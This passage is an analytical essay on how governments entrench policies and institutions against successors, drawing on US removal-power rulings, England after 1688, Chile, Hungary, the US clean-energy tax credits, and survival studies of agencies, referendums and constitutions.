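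The majority relied on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First Bank of the United States, which the first Congress created, and the Second Bank. Both had influenced the currency without being under full presidential control. The Court had hinted at this view in a May 2025 order that called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority protecting the Federal Reserve's independence a year later, dissented from that order. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025), that this independence had the same constitutional basis as that of other agencies.

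The exception is less secure than it may sound, even though the Court upheld it. Trump's lawyers had not disputed the limit on dismissal, so the Court decided the question without a full argument between the parties. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with the *Slaughter* ruling. But she and Justice Samuel Alito mainly objected that the Court was deciding too much too early, so not all four dissenters can be counted as opponents of an independent central bank. The majority also declined to define the "cause" for which a president may dismiss a governor. It said only that the threshold is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

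### Agencies built on a rule that no longer holds

Dozens of American agencies have limits on dismissal like the FTC's. The Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now dismiss most of their members at will, although the Court decided only the FTC's case. But the agencies keep their powers. In similar earlier cases, the Court removed the limit on dismissal from the statute and left the rest in force, and it did not reconsider that approach in *Slaughter*.

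A Congress that gave an agency broad powers because presidents could not direct it may therefore have given those powers to presidents. Taking them back is harder than granting them was, which Gorsuch calls a ratchet. Congress needed only a simple majority and a willing president to delegate the powers, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a bill to withdraw them. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

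In the earlier example of a group that could insulate its programme, the worst a rival could do was shut the programme down. Under the *Slaughter* ruling, the rival could also take over an agency with wide powers and use them for its own purposes, a worse outcome. A group that takes this risk seriously has less reason to combine broad powers with a limit on dismissal. It would do better to write narrower powers and detailed duties into the statute, which a new commissioner cannot change.

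Congress still has other ways to restrict what presidents do with a commission. It can prescribe procedures, refuse to confirm nominees, or require a minimum number of members or a larger majority before the commission acts. Suppose a commission of five needs four votes to act, and the president's party has three seats. The president needs at least one vote from the other party. If he dismisses both of that party's members, the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms somebody else. The four-vote rule would hinder a president who wants to use the commission, but it would let a president who wants it to do nothing get his way, and that is the kind of president Moe's consumer groups feared.

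### What makes the powerful obey a constitution

Courts decided the removal cases, but they cannot be the ultimate reason a constitution binds anyone, because judges have no army. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asked why presidents and majorities obey constitutional rules that constrain them when nobody above them can enforce those rules. Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem in the seventeenth century, arguing that a sovereign who can repeal a law is not bound by it. James Madison, one of the main designers of the American Constitution, dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" that a determined majority would ignore.

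Madison hoped to solve the problem by giving power to people who would want to protect those rights. Levinson points out that this works only if those people have the right incentives and their opponents cannot take their power away. Madison never explained the second condition, and Levinson finds the same gap in much of modern political science. Lewis raised much the same objection to theories of insulated agencies.

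Levinson argues that institutions last when enough powerful groups gain more from keeping them than from overturning them. Losing candidates may accept an election result because the alternative is civil conflict, and parties that expect to take turns in office may leave the courts alone. Drawing on Pierson's work on increasing returns, Levinson adds that lawyers and lobbyists defend a system they have spent years learning. Institutions can also strengthen their own supporters, as when people who gain the vote use it to protect their right to vote.

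The same forces can protect a policy, such as the tax deduction for American mortgages. Levinson suggests they often protect institutions more strongly because an institution makes many decisions whose results nobody can predict. A group that loses under a tax law knows what it would gain from repeal, but a group that loses one Supreme Court case may win the next, so it has less reason to attack the Court itself.

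An arrangement without such support can collapse quickly, even if the Constitution appears to protect it. In 1801 the defeated Federalist party created new federal judgeships and filled them before leaving office. The Constitution gives federal judges life tenure, but the new Republican majority abolished the posts in 1802, and the Supreme Court did not stop it.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board fits this account well. No president ever appointed a member, and the Board never proposed a saving, so nobody had built a career or a business around it, while doctors and hospitals expected it to reduce their income. But the Board is weak evidence for the account, because the traditional doctrine also predicts that the clause would fail. A better test would be a popular board with an equally unenforceable clause, which Congress would have left alone if Levinson is right.

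The removal cases are harder to explain. For 90 years the FTC had most of the advantages that Levinson describes. Companies and lawyers had adapted to it, dozens of agencies followed the same model, and both parties gained from a practice that kept some of their members in place when they lost the presidency. This support may explain why the protection lasted so long, but it did not prevent the protection from ending. Supporters can pressure a legislator who wants to be re-elected, but they have much less influence on nine judges with life tenure, and the majority of those judges had decided that reliance on the old rule should not count. A small body can therefore still end an arrangement in a single decision, even after it has become steadily harder for a legislature to repeal.

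One detail in Gorsuch's opinion supports Levinson more directly. No written rule limits the president's power to dismiss members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, but presidents generally acted as if one did. This fits an unwritten truce between parties that expect to alternate in power, like the one in de Figueiredo's model. If such a truce protected the commissioners, it is now over, and the next Democratic president will probably dismiss Republican commissioners too.

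*Trump v. Cook* tests Levinson's question best because the president lost. Cook stayed in office on the orders of courts that could not have forced him to accept her. Levinson's account suggests that he complied because banks and investors need to know who sets interest rates, and ignoring the ruling would have left them with two competing answers. The majority had a similar concern, and said that leaving the issue open would "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. But Trump has given up little by obeying so far, since the ruling left him free to try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted.

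## Case histories from England, Chile, Hungary and the United States

The claim that investors reward a government for accepting limits rests heavily on one case, England after 1688. *Constitutions and Commitment* begins with kings who broke their word to lenders. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10 per cent and promised to repay it after a year. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, then forced the lenders to renew the loan repeatedly and paid them no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without their consent, and it repaid the principal only in 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

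### Lending to the English Crown after 1688

After James II fled, Parliament offered the throne to William and Mary and used the occasion to protect the people whose property earlier kings had taken. The Crown could no longer tax or legislate alone or dismiss judges at will, and Parliament gained the right to audit spending. From the 1690s Parliament assigned a particular tax to each long-term loan, so that the king could not decide each year whether to pay the interest. The government's lenders founded the Bank of England in 1694. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and because it managed the government's loan accounts, it could withhold new money if the government missed a payment.

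William accepted these limits partly because Parliament promised him enough revenue for a war against France. The settlement mostly let wealthy subjects constrain the king, which fits Elster's later view of constitutions. But the king also gained, because he could borrow far more than his predecessors.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1 million | 6 to 30%, on small short-term loans |
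| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 8 to 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

North and Weingast argue that economic growth alone cannot explain why debt rose from about 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent in nine years. But Parliament also voted much higher taxes in those years. Lenders may therefore have had more confidence in the government's ability to pay as well as in its promises, and the debt figures don't show how much each mattered.

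The interest rates are weaker evidence. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions across Europe explain some of the later fall. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than countries that gave property less protection. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

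However, a series of interest rates can understate an early improvement, because it records only the loans that lenders agreed to make. Before 1688 lenders often refused the Crown altogether. The £1 million that the government borrowed at 14 per cent in 1693 was expensive, but its predecessors could seldom get such a loan.

Another objection, from Stasavage (2002) in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, is that Parliament itself had a reason to default, because most members of both houses were landowners who paid the land tax that serviced the debt. He argues that the creditors were safe when their allies, the Whigs, held enough power to protect them. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the House of Commons, but Whig landowners voted with them on debt and taxes, and the financiers supported the Whigs on religion, the royal succession and war with France. The Tories wanted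 less debt and a lower land tax.

The events of 1710 are a fairly good test, because the party in power changed while the constitution did not. Queen Anne appointed a Tory government that summer, and the Tories won a landslide in October. Bank of England shares fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the creditors a choice. The Whigs still had a majority in the House of Lords, but the queen removed it in 1712 by creating twelve Tory peers. Interest rates fell sharply once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715.

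War does not easily explain the rise in rates, since England had already been at war for eight years by 1710, but peace in 1713 must account for part of the fall. Stasavage estimates, from only a few loans, that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. His later article, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), finds a lasting break in borrowing costs and Bank share prices in 1715, and the size of the Whig majority explains the pattern better than political stability does.

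The argument about 1688 continues. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends 1688 as a turning point but credits different reforms from those North and Weingast chose. The evidence of 1710 suggests, though, that no reforms had made the promise to creditors independent of who governed. The new constitution gave the creditors' political allies several positions from which to block a default, but it protected creditors less whenever those allies lost an election.

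### The rules Pinochet left behind

Chile's military rulers expected their opponents to take power, so the case is closer to Moe's theory than to North and Weingast's. In October 1988 voters refused General Augusto Pinochet another eight years as president. His elected successor, Patricio Aylwin, did not take office until March 1990, so the departing government had about seventeen months to protect its free-market policies from politicians it thought likely to overspend.

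Chile's constitution of 1980 required large majorities for amendments and for "organic" laws on subjects such as elections and the central bank. It also gave some Senate seats to unelected members. Each electoral district had two seats, and a coalition could win both only with more than twice the votes of its nearest rival. A coalition with slightly over a third of the vote could therefore expect about half the seats, which made it very hard for either side to reach the required majorities alone.

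The government added an autonomous central bank in 1989. Its five board members serve staggered ten-year terms, and the bank may not lend to the government except in a foreign war. In *Defusing Democracy*, Boylan argues that outgoing rulers created such banks to protect their interests from the elected governments that would follow. The timing supports her. The 1980 constitution had already promised an autonomous bank, but the government passed the necessary law only nine years later, when it was about to leave office. If it had mainly wanted people to trust its own policy on inflation, it would have gained from acting much earlier.

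Boylan compares Chile with Mexico, where the ruling party felt less immediate danger of losing office and gave its central bank less autonomy in 1993. Mexico's finance ministry kept the final say over exchange-rate policy, which Chile's bank controls itself. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other explanations. Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy* describes a wider debate in Chile in the late 1980s, in which some economists blamed political control of money for the country's long history of inflation. Some of them would have wanted an independent bank no matter who was about to govern. The opposition also negotiated a share of the first board, so the bank was not purely a means of constraining it.

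| Barrier | Time in force after the handover | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Unelected senators | 1990 to 2006 | A constitutional amendment |
| Two seats per district | 1990 to 2015 | A new electoral law |
| Two-thirds or three-fifths to amend the constitution | 1990 to 2022 | An amendment setting four-sevenths |
| Four-sevenths to change organic laws | 1990 to about 2023 | A reduction to an absolute majority |
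| Autonomous central bank | 1990 to the present | |

Removing each of the first four barriers required some support from the right. Right-wing parties gave up the unelected senators partly because elected centre-left presidents had begun to influence who held those seats, which were starting to help the centre-left.

Congress lowered the thresholds during an attempt to replace the whole constitution. In August 2022, shortly before a referendum on a new draft, it reduced the majority needed for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths, or 89 of 155 deputies and 29 of 50 senators. The sponsors argued in their bill (Diario Constitucional, 2022) that this would keep the constitution stable without giving a minority a veto. They also wanted reform to remain possible if voters rejected the draft, which voters did two weeks later. According to *Materias contempladas en la Propuesta Constitucional*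 (2023), by the Chilean think tank LyD, the threshold for organic laws then had to fall too, because it made little sense to protect them as strongly as the constitution. An absolute majority, 78 deputies and 26 senators, can now change them.

Chile's central bank has outlasted the higher voting thresholds that first protected it, and the failed draft constitution of 2022 gives good reason to think it has support that doesn't depend on them. A mostly left-wing convention wrote the draft, and every article needed the votes of two-thirds of the delegates. Nothing carried over from the old constitution by default, so anyone who wanted an autonomous bank had to win a two-thirds vote for it. The draft's table of contents, as El Ciudadano (2022) published it, lists the bank among the autonomous constitutional bodies.

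Inflation had fallen from about 27 per cent in 1990 to under 5 per cent by the end of the decade, which probably won the bank some of its support. But inflation fell across much of Latin America in the same years, and delegates knew that an attack on the bank could alarm voters and investors. Pinochet's government had chosen this arrangement because it feared its opponents, and thirty years later many of those opponents were willing to adopt it themselves.

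### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, was at the height of its power when it tried to bind its successors. In 2010 it won about 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. Orbán told an Austrian newspaper in 2011 that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments, at least on economic legislation.

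Hungary's new constitution reserved many subjects for "cardinal" laws, which parliament can change only with a two-thirds vote of the members present. iDNES.cz's *Volby v Maďarsku 2026* (2026) lists several of these subjects, including the courts, elections, local government, the police, parts of the tax system, family policy and the media. Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, with nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for constitutional judges, compared with four for parliament.

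Some of these officials could outlast the government that chose them and obstruct the next one. A three-member Fiscal Council could veto the budget while public debt was high, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. Officials chosen under Fidesz might therefore have forced a new government with an ordinary majority into an early election by refusing to approve its budget.

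In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election with a two-thirds majority of its own. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, describes his government's aim as dismantling the institutional legacy of sixteen years of Fidesz rule. Parliament amended the constitution in June by 135 votes to 50. According to the Macedonian news site Република's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години*, the amendment bars anyone who has been prime minister for eight years from holding the office again, counting every term since May 1990. This excludes Orbán, who has served for twenty years. The amendment also lets the state close 34 foundations to which Orbán's government had transferred public assets, including 21 universities.

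Parliament passed a second amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally boycotting. The amendment reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. Constitutional judges must now retire at 70, which will remove several of them. Judges can also now start proceedings to dismiss the heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office.

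The amendment's main target was President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Digi24 reports that it ends his term the day after it takes effect. *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua published by New Vision, describes a procedure for removing him if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment.

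Fidesz's barriers failed because a government with a two-thirds majority, 133 of the 199 seats, could change all the protected laws, including those that set the long terms. With one seat fewer, it could have changed only ordinary laws. Fidesz had also designed an electoral system that made two-thirds majorities fairly easy to win, and in 2014 it won exactly 133 seats with about 45 per cent of the vote. Pinochet's electoral system protected his thresholds by keeping both sides below them. Orbán's system helped whichever party came first, and in 2026 a party other than Fidesz did.

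Fidesz had also set a precedent for ending a fixed term early. András Baka, the president of the supreme court, lost his post three and a half years early under the new constitution after he criticised judicial reforms. Baka now considers Magyar's approach justified if it leads to a new constitutional order. Human Rights Watch said the approach recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International said Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure.

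The new majority has also added its own barriers. Under the July amendment, nobody who has sat in parliament for twelve years, or won a seat at three elections, can stand again. The limit applies to every party, but it excludes many of Fidesz's experienced politicians and hardly affects Tisza, which had no members of parliament before this year. A later government will need a two-thirds majority to remove it. Magyar's government has promised a replacement constitution after a public consultation. Whether changing that constitution requires wide agreement will matter more to a future opposition than this summer's repeals.

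### American tax credits and the people who claimed them

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without a supermajority to protect their climate policy. The Senate was split 50 to 50, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Democrats had reason to fear that the next Republican government would undo the policy, because President Trump's first administration had repealed the Obama administration's limits on emissions from power stations. The law mostly offered tax credits to people who bought electric cars, built wind farms or made batteries. Its supporters hoped that businesses and workers would defend the credits, especially as Republican districts attracted much of the factory investment.

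The sponsors also had a more immediate reason to choose tax credits. Congress can pass budget measures by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, whereas a new regulatory programme would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Their choice of tax credits therefore does not prove that they designed the law to last. A later Congress could also use reconciliation to repeal the credits.

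In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that an American reform survives after it passes if it changes the politics around it, in particular if businesses and other groups make large investments that depend on it and old alliances break up. After Congress ended federal control of air fares and routes in 1978, airlines reorganised their networks and new companies entered the market. Congress closed the old regulator a few years later, and few companies were left that could gain from bringing it back.

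The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Its benefits were spread thinly over taxpayers who had little reason to organise, and other people still wanted new tax breaks. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and again in 1993, and gradually restored special treatment for particular groups. Patashnik argues that benefits alone protect a law only weakly, and that the beneficiaries must also have arranged their affairs around it and have some means of defending it.

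On 4 July 2025, less than three years after the original Act, President Trump signed the law that cut the credits. Both laws passed the Senate by 51 to 50.

| Credit | Deadline under the 2022 law | Deadline under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| New electric cars | Bought by the end of 2032 | Bought by 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels | Full credit to 2032, then reduced | Installed by the end of 2025 |
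| Wind and solar farms | Full credit if begun by 2033 or later | Begun by 4 July 2026, or operating by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Full credit if begun by 2033 or later | Full credit if begun by 2033 |
| Clean hydrogen | Begun by the end of 2032 | Begun by the end of 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Begun by the end of 2032 | Unchanged |

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the cuts would save roughly $500 billion over ten years. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, had estimated that repealing all the energy credits would save about $850 billion. This suggests that the law removed somewhat more than half of the credits by value, though the comparison is rough because the two bodies use different models.

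Patashnik's account fits the pattern of cuts fairly well. People who had already bought an electric car with the $7,500 credit lost nothing when later buyers couldn't get it. Carmakers did lose, but many also wanted other things from the same government, such as looser emissions rules. Oil companies supported carbon capture, and utilities and many Republicans supported nuclear power. But these groups had other sources of influence, and Republicans had supported both technologies before 2022. Those two credits may have survived because the new majority liked them, in which case the investments they attracted explain little about why they survived.

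Wind and solar developers lost most of their support despite having invested heavily, but their allies in the Senate won them more time to begin construction. The House bill would have given them 60 days, and the final law gave them a year. The Treasury then tightened the rules on what counts as beginning construction, so even this concession depended partly on officials who opposed the credits.

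Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal all the credits, but only two Republicans voted against the final bill. The bill also extended the 2017 tax cuts, which nearly all Republicans wanted, and members had to accept or reject the whole package. England's creditors had benefited from a similar bargain, because landowners who disliked the land tax still voted with the Whigs. In 2025 the people who benefited from the credits lost out because their representatives valued the credits less than other parts of the bill.

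Supporters of the credits also had little time to organise. Many of the factories announced after 2022 were unfinished in 2025, and people who expect a job at a planned factory are harder to organise than people who already have one. If Patashnik is right, the same credits would have been harder to cut after ten years, but that can't be tested here because Congress cut them in 2025.

### What four chosen cases can prove

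These cases are well known and had dramatic results, and a different selection could easily have given a different impression. President Obama's health law of 2010 also relied on beneficiaries. Millions of people had gained insurance by 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal much of the law through reconciliation and lost in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. In Poland, the coalition that took office in 2023 had an ordinary majority but not the three-fifths it needed to override the president's veto, so it could undo much less of its predecessor's work than Magyar has. Replacing Hungary and the tax credits with these two cases would make both devices look much stronger.

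How durable a law appears also depends on when the account ends. In March 2026, a historian could reasonably have called Hungary's two-thirds laws durable because they had lasted more than fourteen years. But Fidesz had governed throughout, so no opponent had yet tried to remove them. A law's survival under a government that supports it is weak evidence of how hard it would be for opponents to remove.

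A single case can still refute a general claim. Hungary shows that a two-thirds requirement does not always protect a policy from a newly elected government, and the credits show that large benefits in the opponents' own districts do not always protect one either. The cases are more informative where something changed while much else stayed the same, as when the Tories took over an unaltered English constitution or when Chile's convention voted on the central bank without a default in its favour. Such comparisons can make one explanation more plausible than another.

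Four cases cannot show how often a device works or how many years it adds to the life of a policy. They differ in too many ways, from the century to the type of government, and we cannot observe what would have happened in Hungary if Tisza had fallen one seat short. Estimating those effects requires data on many agencies and laws, including those that disappeared and that no historian has studied.

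## Statistical studies of how long agencies, policies and constitutions last

A sample that consists mainly of survivors makes institutions seem to last longer than they do, even if the sample is large. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared lists of American federal agencies from 1923 and 1973 and found that only about 15 per cent of those on the first list had closed. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither list, so his method missed many short-lived agencies. Lewis used an official directory to trace 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that soon disappeared. By the end of 1997, 250 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended.

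### Insulated agencies in the United States

Many of the 250 endings were reorganisations. For example, the government's present drug enforcement agency replaced four older narcotics agencies, and Lewis counts all four as terminated. In almost every case another agency took over the work. The 59 per cent therefore measures how often an organisational design ends, and the government gives up the task itself much less often.

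The lifespans of agencies still open in 1997 are unknown, and leaving those agencies out would make the average life look too short. Lewis used survival models, which treat each of them as having lasted at least until then, to estimate how each kind of insulation changed an agency's lifespan. His models account for other differences between agencies, such as their function, whether they were temporary, and whether government was divided when they began.

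The first column of figures below comes from converting his coefficients into multiples of a typical lifespan, and the second gives his own estimates.

| Feature of the agency | Typical lifespan multiplied by | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the president's normal budget review | 4.1 | About 60%, against 20% without the exemption |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
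| Regulatory function | 2.6 | About 48%, against 25% |
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | About a third as high |

A commission without fixed terms or party limits lasts about half as long as a similar agency with a single head. Adding both raises its expected life to about two and a half times that of the single-headed agency.

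Lewis's fifty-year figures are partly extrapolated. His data cover only about fifty years, so he could follow almost none of the agencies for that long, and the estimates depend on the shape of the curve he fitted. His fifteen-year estimate, which is based on more data, is that being created by statute raises an agency's chance of surviving that long by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Another problem with the budget exemption is that Lewis knew which agencies had one but not when they got it. Most had it from the start, but an agency that lasts forty years has more time to win an exemption than one that closes after three, so some may have won it only after they had already lasted a long time. The same problem affects agencies that Congress shielded from presidential reorganisation plans. Only one of them ended, but an independent regulator that opened in the 1950s counted as shielded only if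 it still existed in 1977.

Lewis's own explanation is that Congress has little wish to close insulated agencies, and the results for fixed terms and party limits matter most for it. But only 59 agencies had fixed terms, and the estimate for them is compatible with anything from a slightly shorter life to one almost three times as long. The result for party limits is clearer, although it comes from only 23 agencies.

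A president can also change what an agency does without closing it. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's study of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the Board through appointments. An agency's survival is therefore weak evidence that its original policy survived.

Elections also affected how long agencies survived. An agency's risk of ending in any given year was 65 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one that held the White House at its creation, so Moe's interest groups seem to have had good reason to fear a change of president. The risk was about 60 per cent higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, which fits the prediction that more veto players make repeal harder.

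All these agencies operated when courts generally protected commissioners with fixed terms from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the estimates for fixed terms and party limits may no longer apply to new commissions.

### Policies that narrowly passed or failed

Legislators choose which agencies to insulate, and they may choose the ones that would have lasted anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much insulation helps. Studies of laws face a similar problem, because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff dealt with this by comparing policies that narrowly passed in American state referendums with those that narrowly failed. His paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), follows more than 800 state policies that voters have decided on since 1900.

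The method, called regression discontinuity, compares proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed. If proposals need 50 per cent of the vote to become law, two that get 50.3 and 49.7 per cent are likely to be much alike, whereas two that get 70 and 30 per cent probably differ in many ways. Bad weather on polling day might have reversed either of the close results. If a researcher plots the share of policies in force decades later against the original vote, the effects of popularity should appear as a smooth line, and a sudden jump at 50 per cent estimates the effect of passing. The method fails if something else also changes at the threshold, for instance because officials can manipulate a close count.

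Freitas-Groff studied votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. He estimates that passing raised the chance that a policy was in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

The 80 per cent figure alone would exaggerate the importance of the vote. Of every 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 40 would probably have been in force a century later even if they had narrowly failed, because their supporters would have tried again and won. The gap between policies that passed and those that failed shrank mostly in the first few decades and hardly at all after that.

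The hundred-year estimate can only come from votes before about 1924, and policies from that period may not be a good guide to current ones. The estimates also describe close votes, which may not be a good guide to decisive ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) raises this problem for local votes on school spending. Narrow approval raised house prices, but places that vote decisively may differ from places that are evenly split, so approval by a large majority might have a different effect. Freitas-Groff addressed this problem with a simulation, in which the effect of passing policies with more than 55 per cent support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular proposals are more likely to pass eventually.

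Repeated votes also complicate the comparison. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that districts that narrowly reject a proposal may approve it a few years later, so a later comparison mixes the effects of both votes. The 40 points are therefore the effect of one result when the losers are free to try again. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect would be about 60 points if the losers never tried again, under the strong assumption that winning on a first attempt has the same effect as winning on a later one.

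Supporters of a failed proposal do not always learn much from the defeat. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied American municipalities that voted on preserving land. They found no systematic pattern in how municipalities revised proposals after a first failure, although voters seemed to respond well to revisions.

### Barriers or inattention

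If formal barriers kept these policies in place, they should last longer where they are harder to change. Freitas-Groff found little difference between states with different requirements for putting a measure on the ballot. Repeal was slightly less common in states that require more than a simple majority to pass a referendum, but the overall pattern was similar and the estimates were imprecise.

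He also found no evidence that having a policy in place increased support for it over time, or that people changed their minds in response to it. This counts against the idea, shared by Pierson, Patashnik and Levinson, that people adapt to an arrangement and then defend it. But they mostly had large programmes and institutions in mind, and many of the state policies were much smaller.

Loss of interest is the explanation that best fits his data. A referendum usually takes place when an issue is getting unusual attention. Attention then returns to normal, and few people try to reopen the question, whichever side won. Policies that had received more news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. Neither a policy's effect on public finances nor a rating of its overall importance made a difference, so triviality alone does not explain why policies persisted.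 Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the estimated effect larger.

A policy can therefore survive even when it is not hard to change and no longer has majority support, because the majority never considers it. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or absent, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want.

This is weaker evidence against formal barriers than it may appear. Comparing states cannot show what would happen if changing a law took no effort, because it takes some effort in every state, whether opponents have to collect signatures or persuade a legislature. A small obstacle may protect a law that people seldom think about but may not stop determined opponents.

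The study also mainly records whether a policy is in force, which suits a ban better than a tax. Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. But bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes followed a similar course. A single vote seems to have a less lasting effect when the two sides can compromise.

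### The lifespan of constitutions

Constitutions are formally harder to change than most laws, yet they do not last especially long. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that about half of constitutions last less than 19 years and that only about one in five lasts 50 years.

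*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) used survival models to separate the effects of a constitution's design from those of events such as wars and coups. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups took part in writing them, if they were more detailed, and if they were easier to amend. Making a constitution hard to amend may therefore shorten its life, because opponents who cannot change one clause have a reason to replace the whole document.

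*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review essay, reports a finding that each decade between a country's previous constitution and its current one reduced the likelihood of replacement by 12 per cent. A stable country may keep its constitutions for a long time whatever they contain, so some of the apparent benefits of good design may come from the country's stability.

The result on amendment has a more specific weakness, because its measure of how easy a constitution was to amend depended partly on how often countries had amended theirs, after allowing for social and political conditions. A country with cooperative parties could therefore score as flexible because of its politics rather than its amendment rules, and such parties are also less likely to discard a constitution.

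### The dispute over amendment rules

Ginsburg and Melton later found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that written amendment rules predicted constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. In their analysis of 790 constitutions, no measure of formal amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect, and some estimated effects were the opposite of what was expected.

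Germany and Japan give reason to doubt that formal rules alone determine how often a constitution is amended. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes an earlier classification that put both countries, along with the United States, in the group with the most difficult rules. Yet between 1949 and 2025 Germany amended its constitution more than 60 times and Japan never did. The same rule can have different effects in a parliament controlled by a dominant party and in one divided among many small parties.

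Ginsburg and Melton measured amendment culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, not by surveying attitudes. But a new constitution often keeps the old amendment rule, so a low rate may reflect the rule as much as the culture. By this measure, American culture is extremely hostile to amendment because the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never successfully amended. However, amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, which is enough by itself to explain the record.

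*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) avoids the circularity by measuring culture separately, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's ratings of national cultures. It covers up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries. More individualistic societies, and those that think further ahead, amended their constitutions more often, while those that dislike uncertainty amended them less often. However, ratings from modern surveys may not reliably reflect attitudes under a much older constitution.

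*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter by Tsebelis, defends the view that amendment rules matter. He argues that strict rules prevent amendments, while lenient rules allow them but don't cause them. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have few amendments, while the number in countries with lenient rules should vary widely, depending on what their politicians want.

He also objects to how earlier researchers measured strictness. Some looked mainly at the size of the majority and others at the number of bodies that must agree, but countries often use one in place of the other. Among countries where a single body can amend the constitution, 89 per cent require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52 per cent of those where three bodies must agree. A measure based on majorities alone would make many countries in the second group look more flexible than they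 are.

Tsebelis combined both features in an index and applied it to 103 democracies. He asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into fundamental, significant and insignificant ones, and his team did this for countries where nobody replied. His estimates imply that a country near the flexible end of the index, at 0.5, amends its constitution in about 37 years out of 100, and that a country near the rigid end, at 1.5, does so in about 7. Without insignificant amendments, the figures are about 18 and 3.

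The number of amendments also varied less among countries with stricter rules, as he had predicted, and this pattern was stronger for important amendments. This may be partly arithmetic, because the number of amendments cannot fall below zero, so countries that average almost none have little room to differ. The evidence that stricter rules affect the average number of amendments was weaker for fundamental amendments than for all amendments together.

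Tsebelis attributes the earlier null result partly to the use of ordinary regression, which does not test for differences in variation. But an ordinary regression on his own data shows that stricter rules go with fewer amendments. The different index and the exclusion of undemocratic countries probably explain more of the disagreement.

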